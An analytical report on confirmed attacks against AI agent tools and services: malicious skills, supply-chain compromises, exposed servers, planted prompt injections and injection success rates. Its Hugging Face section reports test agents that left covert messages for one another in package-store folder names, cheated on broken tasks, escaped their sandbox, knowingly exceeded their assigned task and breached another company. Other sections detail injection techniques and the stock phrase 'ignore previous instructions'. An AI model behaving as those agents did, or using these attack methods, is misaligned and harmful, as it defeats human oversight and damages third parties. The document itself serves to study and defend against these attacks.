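Holzbauer and colleagues collected the verdicts that three marketplaces publish about their own skills. The flagged share was 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Most of the gap between ClawHub and skills.sh arose because the sites used different scanners. When the researchers ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from both, it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh.

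The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Among the flagged skills, 72% were flagged by only one scanner.

Scanners often flag a skill as "suspicious" rather than "malicious". In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) looked at 61,990 ClawHub skills in June and found that at least one of the site's three scanners had flagged 39%. The scanner built on a language model had labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Those 210 are 0.3% of the skills examined, which is close to the counts made by hand. Reporting both "suspicious" and "malicious" skills as malware would overstate the problem many times over.

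Scanners often flag harmless skills as malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), four scanner set-ups flagged between 28% and 82% of 60 harmless skills, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed two-thirds of the malicious skills. *SkillGate* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 17% and 50% for two scanners, each at its most favourable setting. Hou and Yang measured a rate of 92% for another scanner. Many of these false alarms come from security tools, because a program that tests for stolen passwords has to contain much of the same material as one that steals them. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills, and most of the highest-scoring ones turned out on inspection to be legitimate security tools.

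False alarms do the most damage when the thing a scanner looks for is rare. Suppose a share p of all skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share r of those but also flags a share f of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is then

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Guo and colleagues measured r and f on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table below applies their results to an imaginary marketplace of 100,000 skills in which 0.16%, or 160, are malicious.

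| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (r) | Harmless skills flagged (f) | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 139 | 15,475 | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 35 | 100 | 26% |

The Sentry scanner had the best overall score in the test, and it misses only three of the 160 malicious skills. But it would flag 23.5% of the marketplace, and about 149 out of every 150 flags would be wrong. If ten times as many skills were malicious, the flagged share would rise only to 24.6%, so that share is almost useless for estimating how many skills are malicious. For half of its flags to be right, the scanner could raise only one false alarm per 630 harmless skills.

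VirusTotal appears to raise far fewer false alarms, but the test was biased in its favour because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. VirusTotal's detection rate also depends on which attacks are in the sample. It caught 88% of the 703 real malicious skills, most of which used the fake-helper trick, but few of the more varied attacks that Guo and colleagues generated for the test.

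A direct check supports the calculation. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill. They used a language model to compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub project, and only 15 cases still looked suspicious. That is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills. The check also excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare them with.

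The result is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 were safe. An attacker can get a convincing background by copying a genuine project, as the one behind the Paperclip skills did. The researchers also gave the model at most 200 lines from the SKILL.md and README files, so it could have missed malicious instructions further down. VirusTotal has found such instructions after more than 800 blank lines.

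### From listings to victims

None of these studies measures harm. Estimating it would require knowing how many people installed each malicious skill, how often the attack worked and what the victims lost. Liu, Chen and colleagues link the espionage campaign GTG-1002 to a malicious skill, but their own reference to Anthropic's report describes malicious MCP servers, so the campaign does not provide a known victim of a malicious skill.

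The share of listings that are malicious is a poor measure of the risk to users, because people install some skills far more often than others. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills had received 47% of all downloads. Pandey and colleagues left unused skills out of their sample, reasoning that a skill nobody installs puts nobody at risk. Popular skills may also be safer, since in February Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. But in July the Paperclip copies reached the same site's trending list, and attackers who choose names that people search for are trying to get more installs than average.

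The counts also miss attacks that happen elsewhere or later. Liu, Chen and colleagues could not see skills that companies keep private or that people share directly. A snapshot records only what a skill contained on one day. The Paperclip copies were online for nine days before the attacker added malicious instructions, so a researcher who collected them on 10 July would have found nothing wrong with their text.

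Even a correct rate is a poor guide to the number of attacks when a marketplace is growing quickly. When Liu, Chen and colleagues checked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. If the share of malicious skills had stayed at 0.16%, the number of malicious skills would have grown from 157 to almost 2,000.

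## Which other attacks on agent tools and services are confirmed?

Attackers have also reached agent users through the ordinary software that agents are built from, MCP servers, and flaws in agent programs exposed to the internet. In July 2026, AI agents themselves broke into a company. One of the best-documented attacks was on LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call hundreds of language models. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically, so people can have it on their computers without knowing.

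### How criminals poisoned LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated pipeline that builds their releases. Trivy's own pipeline on GitHub was misconfigured, so when an outsider proposed a change to the code, the pipeline would run the outsider's version with access to Aqua's secrets.

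In late February 2026 someone used this mistake to steal an access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected all but one of the version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines, so projects set to use an older, trusted version got malware instead. More than 10,000 pipelines referred to that add-on, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). The malware copied each pipeline's secrets and then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the output they expected.

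LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes its compromise began with Trivy. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers bypassed the project's release process and uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to the Python registry PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. In the first version, the attackers put the malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program loaded that part. In the second, they added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings where developers usually keep their keys for AI services. They sent everything to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

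Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, almost exactly three hours after the first upload. The longer period looks more likely because, according to a post on DEV Community (2026), researchers at FutureSearch raised the alarm at about 12:30, more than an hour after a 40-minute window would have closed. The researchers had received LiteLLM through an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor.

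The number of victims is unknown. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts normal downloads at 3.4 million a day, or about 94,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. Many of those would have been older, clean versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for servers, was safe because its developers had specified the exact version of every component.

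The evidence that the attackers used what they stole is firmer. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) is a log of the wider campaign on ramimac.me, kept by Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz. It summarises a Wiz investigation of thefts through Trivy, LiteLLM and two other products. Wiz found that the attackers tested whether stolen keys still worked, mapped the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, and copied code repositories and databases. Kudelski Security investigated a case in which an intruder used keys stolen through Trivy to search 24 storage areas. Investigators found five unencrypted private keys in those areas.

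Snyk attributes the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua considers the same group the plausible culprit in the March attack on Trivy, where the malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua notes that anyone could have added the label to mislead investigators, but the code and methods also resembled the group's earlier work. According to Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), the group had made money by mining cryptocurrency, renting out hijacked machines as proxies, and selling stolen data. According to McCarthy's log, two alleged members were arrested in Australia in August 2026.

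### Did an AI bot start it?

A bot called hackerbot-claw attacked Trivy's pipeline, and some accounts trace the LiteLLM attack to this AI agent. StepSecurity (2026) described the bot as autonomous and wrote that it stole the Trivy token on 28 February, but somebody else had probably taken the token already.

McCarthy's log rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. A timeline on blog.stephane-robert.info, which Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs, shows an earlier suspicious proposed change at 00:18 UTC on 27 February. BoostSecurity links that proposal to an account named MegaGame10418. Someone was using the stolen token by 12:01 that day, fifteen hours before hackerbot-claw's proposal arrived at 03:17 on 28 February. Aqua's own review, quoted in McCarthy's log, found that the bot's behaviour differed from the other activity.

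The bot may still have been involved. BoostSecurity found that on 28 February Aqua's hijacked account created branches (working copies of the code) named with a robot and a lobster emoji, the same name the bot gave its own proposals, so whoever ran the bot may also have had the token. BoostSecurity's earlier report, *MegaGame10418* (2026), described that account as a throwaway linked to the bot's campaign, so one person could have controlled both. Flare credits TeamPCP with the February theft, making it a third candidate.

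There is no evidence that the autonomous bot took part in the attack on LiteLLM, even if it did steal the first token almost four weeks earlier. The first-hand reports on the March attacks describe a criminal group that prepared forged commits, fixed a botched first release within minutes and flooded the discussion page with spam to slow the response.

### Nx, Amazon Q and Cline

Three other attacks on developers' tools also began in the automation around a project's code, but in each one the attacker used an AI agent in some way.

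Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. In August 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in its GitHub pipeline, stole a publishing token and released malicious versions on npm, which stayed up for several hours on 26 and 27 August. The Nx maintainers confirmed the compromise. The malware looked for wallets and keys, as an infostealer would, but it also checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool or Amazon Q installed. If so, it started the agent with its permission checks switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. Some agents refused. The malware then published the results in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Wiz counted more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in the leaked material.

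Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that nearly a million people had installed in the editor VS Code. In July 2025 an outsider used a badly configured build credential to add a prompt to the agent's source code, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped it from running and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the prompt was deliberately defective and meant as a warning, a claim nobody can check.

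The attacker who compromised Cline, another coding agent, probably got in through an AI agent that Cline's developers used to sort bug reports on GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way for anybody to take control of that agent by writing instructions in the title of a report, and eventually steal the project's publishing tokens. The developers fixed the vulnerability but failed to revoke the right token. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The immediate harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it is an agent that can run commands on users' machines, and they had not asked for it.

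### Malicious tool servers

An MCP server is a convenient place to steal from because agents pass their work through it. The first known criminal case, in September 2025, required one line of code.

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had published the code of an official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a developer using the name phanpak copied the code and uploaded it to npm as "postmark-mcp" on 15 September. On 17 September he released version 1.0.16, which added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address he controlled. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that its own service was unaffected. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), a record from Google's open-source security team, independently confirms that the package stole email this way.

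The agent could not detect the extra recipient, because it never appeared in anything the model processed. The server simply sent the email and reported success. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, since the attacker never gave it an instruction.

Koi, which discovered the package, estimated that it was exposing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, but does not report seeing any stolen emails. Its figures are guesses based on 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that 20% of these were in active use, that each active copy belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But the package had only 1,643 downloads in total, some of them presumably by scanners and some before the malicious version existed.

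The dates show that the developer uploaded all fifteen clean versions within about two days, though Koi also uses the case to warn that a tool can be safe for months before becoming malicious. If new packages had to wait a week before anyone could install them, the clean versions would not have earned any trust. The developer gave no explanation but deleted the package after Koi contacted him. The deletion did not help people who had already installed it.

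The method has spread to other servers, though the evidence of harm is weaker. In June 2026 OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) listed a package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. Its code ran as soon as someone installed it, before any agent could connect, and sent details such as the computer's name to an outside server. The record identifies no victims. An attacker might use such details to choose targets, but researchers sometimes use similar code to test how many people fall for a lookalike name.

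### Exposed servers and servers that attackers entered

Many agent programs run on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Security companies can easily count these servers by scanning, but a reachable server may be protected by a password, fully updated or ignored by attackers. Finding out whether an attacker has got in usually requires access to the server, or a decoy set up to record attacks.

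Confirmed attacks have targeted two flaws in Langflow, a program for assembling agents from visual building blocks. Both flaws let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the first as exploited, and the security company Trend Micro then documented attackers using it to add servers to Flodrix, a network of hijacked machines that can flood websites with traffic. The second flaw became public in March 2026, and the security company Sysdig recorded attacks on it within 20 hours, before anyone had published working attack code.

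Attackers took longer to exploit Flowise, a similar program. In September 2025, its developers disclosed that a flaw in the part that connects to MCP servers also let outsiders run code. The security company VulnCheck first reported attacks in April 2026. Most of the coverage mentioned the 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers that were reachable at the time, but VulnCheck had seen attacks from only one internet address. The number of servers the attacker entered is unknown.

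The gap between the two kinds of evidence is even wider for OpenClaw. Censys, a company that maps the internet, found more than 21,000 reachable installations on 31 January 2026, but many would have required an access token. The clearest early theft from an OpenClaw user came through malware on the victim's computer, not an exposed server. In February the security company Hudson Rock found that an infostealer had taken the victim's OpenClaw settings, including the access token and keys. The malware had no special function for OpenClaw and was copying any file that looked as though it might hold secrets.

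Attackers also exaggerate. Before TeamPCP turned to Trivy, it broke into cloud servers in bulk, more than 59,000 of them in under 48 hours by the count on its own control panel. Flare used decoy servers to identify 185 compromised installations of the server software Docker in one phase of the group's activity. The two figures cover different campaigns, so the smaller one doesn't disprove the larger, but only Flare's comes from outside the group.

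### When the attacker is an AI agent

Hackerbot-claw searched GitHub for projects with faulty pipelines between 21 February and 2 March 2026. According to StepSecurity, its account described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Nobody has shown how much of the work a person did. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous" and confirms that it ran its own code in three of the six projects it attacked, including Trivy.

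The bot attempted prompt injection once, against a project that used a Claude-based agent in its pipeline. Orca Security (2026) reports that the project's defences detected and blocked the attempt. The attacks that worked relied on well-known mistakes in pipeline settings.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, was far larger, and no malicious person directed it. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents in sandboxes without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research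 model was responsible for most of the attack.

The agents could install software packages from Artifactory, an internal store. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another there. By late June, agents in ExploitGym runs had used a flaw to gain administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

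OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it had seen, but about a day after the tests resumed, agents were communicating through Artifactory again, writing their messages in folder names instead of files. That same day, agents exploited another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents were trying to do. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the exercises were broken and could not be solved as intended, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, these agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they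 had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and taking part anyway. The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents to analyse most of it, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They also did not check OpenAI's own account. The attacking agents' motives are therefore less certain than the list of systems they entered.

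According to OpenAI's report on the break-in, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the board. On 11 July another agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files and credentials when they processed it. Agents then used a flaw in the same processing system to run commands, and controlled the hijacked servers through a public dataset that the servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

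Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The company reported that it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its network.

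Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People were still responsible for the conditions that made the breach possible, because they had given the agents impossible tasks by mistake, reduced their safeguards and let the tests continue after a warning. The breach belongs in its own category in any count of attacks because, although the damage was real, it is little evidence of what criminals want or which targets they would choose.

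### Which of these attacks were new?

An attack is new to agents if it would have failed, or made no sense, against ordinary software. Most of these incidents involved little that was new by that standard, and several involved nothing new.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | What depended on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials | Nothing |
| Nx | Flaw in a build pipeline | Malware asked the victim's agents to find secrets |
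| Amazon Q | Badly configured build credential | The harmful code was a prompt |
| Cline | Stolen token | Probably the theft of the token, by prompt injection |
| postmark-mcp | Copy of an official package | Nothing in the method |
| Langflow and Flowise | Flaws that let strangers run code | Nothing |
| Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and server flaws | The attackers were agents |

Cline is the only case where a weakness in an agent probably let the attackers in. In the other cases, they got in by established methods and used agents only afterwards, if at all. The agents also performed poorly for the attackers. Amazon Q's prompt never ran, some of the agents on Nx victims' machines refused to help, and the one project that hackerbot-claw attacked by prompt injection blocked the attempt. This record may make the defenders look more successful than they were, because investigators know how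 to trace a stolen token or a malicious package, while a successful prompt injection can leave no trace except an agent's apparently normal actions.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. A skilled human intruder could have used each of the flaws, and companies have long known to keep credentials out of public files and to limit what one server can reach. But the attack was new in how it was carried out, with hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and trying variations around the clock. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

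Because these attacks mix old methods with new ones, builders can learn about the old ones from attacks elsewhere, before anyone uses them against agents. BoostSecurity says its scanner identified the flaw in Trivy's pipeline on 29 November 2025, 90 days before the token theft, though it does not say whether it told Aqua. LiteLLM fixes component versions in its Docker image, an ordinary precaution that protected the image's users from an attack nobody had predicted. The precaution has limits. While preparing the malicious Trivy release, the attackers fixed one component to an exact version of their own, a change that looked like good security practice.

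## How often is text planted to hijack agents, and does it work?

Among the incidents above, only the theft of Cline's publishing token probably began with an indirect prompt injection. Successful injections are hard to trace, so researchers have also searched web pages and forums for instructions that people plant for agents to read. They have found thousands, mostly pranks or attempts to keep AI bots away. There is little evidence that agents obey these instructions outside experiments.

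### From an email to an action

The supplier's email to the bookkeeper, with its line of white text asking for last month's invoices, shows how much has to go right for the attacker:

1. The agent has to open the message. Anyone can send an email, but a web page works only if an agent visits it.
2. The text has to reach the model. A tool that strips formatting removes the white colour and leaves the words, which helps the attacker. Other tools drop comments and technical headers, and some platforms filter out suspicious text.
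3. The model has to act on the instruction instead of treating it as part of the supplier's message. Many models now ignore such text or warn the user.
4. The agent needs a tool and the permission to do what the attacker wants. An order to delete a database achieves nothing if the agent can only read and send mail.
5. The harness has to let the action through. If it asks for approval before writing to a new address, the bookkeeper can refuse.

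The attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Most published success rates cover mainly the third step. Some researchers have formalised a longer sequence of steps as the "promptware kill chain".

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed that the whole sequence could run without a mistake by the victim. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. The attacker's email got past Microsoft's injection filter because it was worded as if for its human recipient. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the hidden instruction to put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically,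 sending the text to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstration and not a confirmed attack.

### What people plant on web pages

The best count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they counted 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

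Site operators had planted 81% of these on their own sites. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An agent doesn't receive these instructions if its tool passes on only the page's text. The Internet Archive had saved some of the pages a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an instruction then.

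The researchers added 3,312 instructions from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some fit more than one category.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
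| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal secrets or the system prompt |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a harmful command, such as deleting every file. These and the 13 attempts at theft make up about 1% of the total.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, but its malicious category covers theft and destruction, for which Khodayari and colleagues found 170 examples. If Google started from a similar number, the increase was probably no more than about a hundred instructions among billions of pages. Google also doesn't mention adjusting for the size of each edition, which varies between two and three billion pages.

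Google rated the attackers' skill as low. Most of the malicious instructions seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. But Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow, because a hijacked agent can now do more for an attacker and criminals can use agents to automate their work.

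According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and inferred that the people who wrote them shared tools, a sign of more organised activity. Copying is a simpler explanation for much of this. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of all instructions, and the most common one, the request for random numbers, appears on 373 hosts. A site owner can easily copy a line like that from another site.

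### The advertisement reviewer

Unit 42 gave a more alarming account in March 2026, describing web-based injection as "actively weaponized". Its clearest criminal case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions telling an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the advert.

The attacker made 24 attempts on this page. Some were in text that had zero size or sat far off the edge of the screen. Others were encoded, translated into several languages or split between parts of the page, and one script added its instruction only after a delay, when a quick scan would have finished. The attacker had labelled the methods by layer in the page's code. They apparently tried so many because they didn't know which version would reach the model.

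Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an advertisement checker in real use. Shoppers may have lost money to the scam, but that wouldn't show the hidden text helped it get published.

Unit 42's twelve other examples are more mixed, and include instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes, make a donation, delete a database and print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author wanted, not by the chance of success, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its cases, while the largest group, at 28.6%, only sought irrelevant output. Unit 42 and Google therefore disagree less about the evidence than their language suggests.

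Unit 42 also opened its own article with an instruction for AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not follow them. A keyword search could easily flag that instruction as an injection too.

These searches miss the places a careful attacker would prefer. A public archive contains no private email or shared company documents, and little social media. A site can also show a malicious instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. The low count is good evidence about the open web but weak evidence about inboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim.

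### The injections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and many of its members were personal assistants running on OpenClaw. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, the same days attackers began filling ClawHub with malicious skills. It counted 506 posts containing prompt injections, or 2.6%, which is more than 3,000 times the share of web pages containing them in the October crawl. The comparison is rough because the methods differed, and the report doesn't describe checking the 506 posts by hand. Still, it makes sense that people plant more instructions where nearly every reader is an agent.

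The requests in the published examples were modest. One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the posts, nearly all identical, asking any agent that read them to upvote the post and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam also found 28 comments containing commands for agents to run, 17 of them from one account. The command in the example they print would have made an agent follow the commenter. It would have used the agent's own access key, but sent the key only to Moltbook.

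Tran (2026) wrote in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a single malicious actor was behind most of the injection activity. That fits the 28 comments but not the 506 posts, of which the most active account wrote 12%. Riegler explained in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the agents to use these tactics.

Riegler and Gautam warned that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents could be a "dormant botnet" that injections might activate, but they did not measure how many agents obeyed injections. Tran cites findings by Wiz that only about 17,000 people owned those accounts, roughly 88 each, so even if every agent had complied, there would have been far fewer separate victims.

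### When agents obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow planted instructions that are already on the web. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a different planted instruction, and gave every model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, and closed commercial models in 0.6% (5 of 800).

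Models followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received its full HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of that difference arose because the longer HTML versions overloaded some models, which then produced no usable answer. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

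At these rates, an agent using a commercial model to read random web pages would follow a planted instruction about once in 20 million pages, and the instruction would usually be a request for nonsense. The models in the test could only write summaries, so the results don't show what an agent with tools would have done.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Zenity's researchers tested live agents on the Moltbook forum by posting links to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints from over 70 countries had visited it. The agents found the posts during their scheduled checks of the forum and followed the links without a person's help. The researchers went no further than a harmless request that recorded each visit.

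Following a link is a weak form of obedience, since reading linked pages may be part of an agent's job. But the visits show that an outsider with few resources could get new text in front of many agents, which completes the first step of an attack and part of the second. The Decoder also reports that posts written as stories worked while crude injections failed. The crude approach, ordering the model to drop its task and do something else, accounts for 99% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

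Cline is still the clearest case in which planted text probably contributed to real damage, though the evidence is circumstantial. None of the counts of planted text, on the web or on Moltbook, identifies anyone who lost money or data because an agent obeyed the text.

### Success rates against current models

Developers test their models with much stronger attacks than those on the open web. A common benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which participants try to hijack agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the company's latest model performed against 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in early 2026. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing data and making unauthorised payments. Figures for Claude models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder.

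| Model | Figures published | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |

The two companies may have used different attacks, so it is safer to compare results from the same company than results from different ones. Later models may do better still. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

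OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell only to about a third. One likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to run the internal tests. Training against one attacker can improve a model's resistance to that attacker more than its resistance to others.

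The software around a model can matter more than the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May, 31.5% of attempts to hijack it succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Someone who runs the same model through another company's software may not get that protection. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but the test was small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, as many as 2.3% of real situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

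Fixed sets of attacks probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The contestants wrote their attacks months before Astra's release, so they could not adapt them to it. But these attacks are far more skilful than most attacks people have planted on the web. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly warns against reading such percentages as the probability of a real breach.

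The companies made these improvements before anyone had documented large losses from prompt injection, so they were proactive investments. It is unclear how much harm the improvements prevented. Criminals may be trying prompt injection and failing, or they may not be trying hard because it is still easier to publish a skill with a fake prerequisite.

### Why a low rate can still mean a high risk

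An attacker can try many times at almost no cost. If each attempt has a chance p of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the 0.21% from OpenAI's internal tests, the chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% |
| 15 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 330 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

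Most criminals don't need to break into one particular mailbox. At the same rate, an attacker who sends the bookkeeper's email to 10,000 agents would hijack 21 of them on average. If half of those can reach something worth stealing, and one in five of that half can send it out without approval, the attacker is left with about two victims. That may be plenty, since the email cost almost nothing to send.

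Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reports that in February Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.6 while the model operated a system through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts 79% success after eight attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so the number of attempts matters much less where the agent's environment tightly limits what an attacker can do.

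Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Thousands of agents may run the same model in the same harness, so wording that works on one is likely to work on many others. An attacker can test variations privately on a copy of the agent and send out only the one that succeeds. The average of 21 victims in 10,000 could then reflect almost no victims from most emails and hundreds or thousands from a rare one that works.

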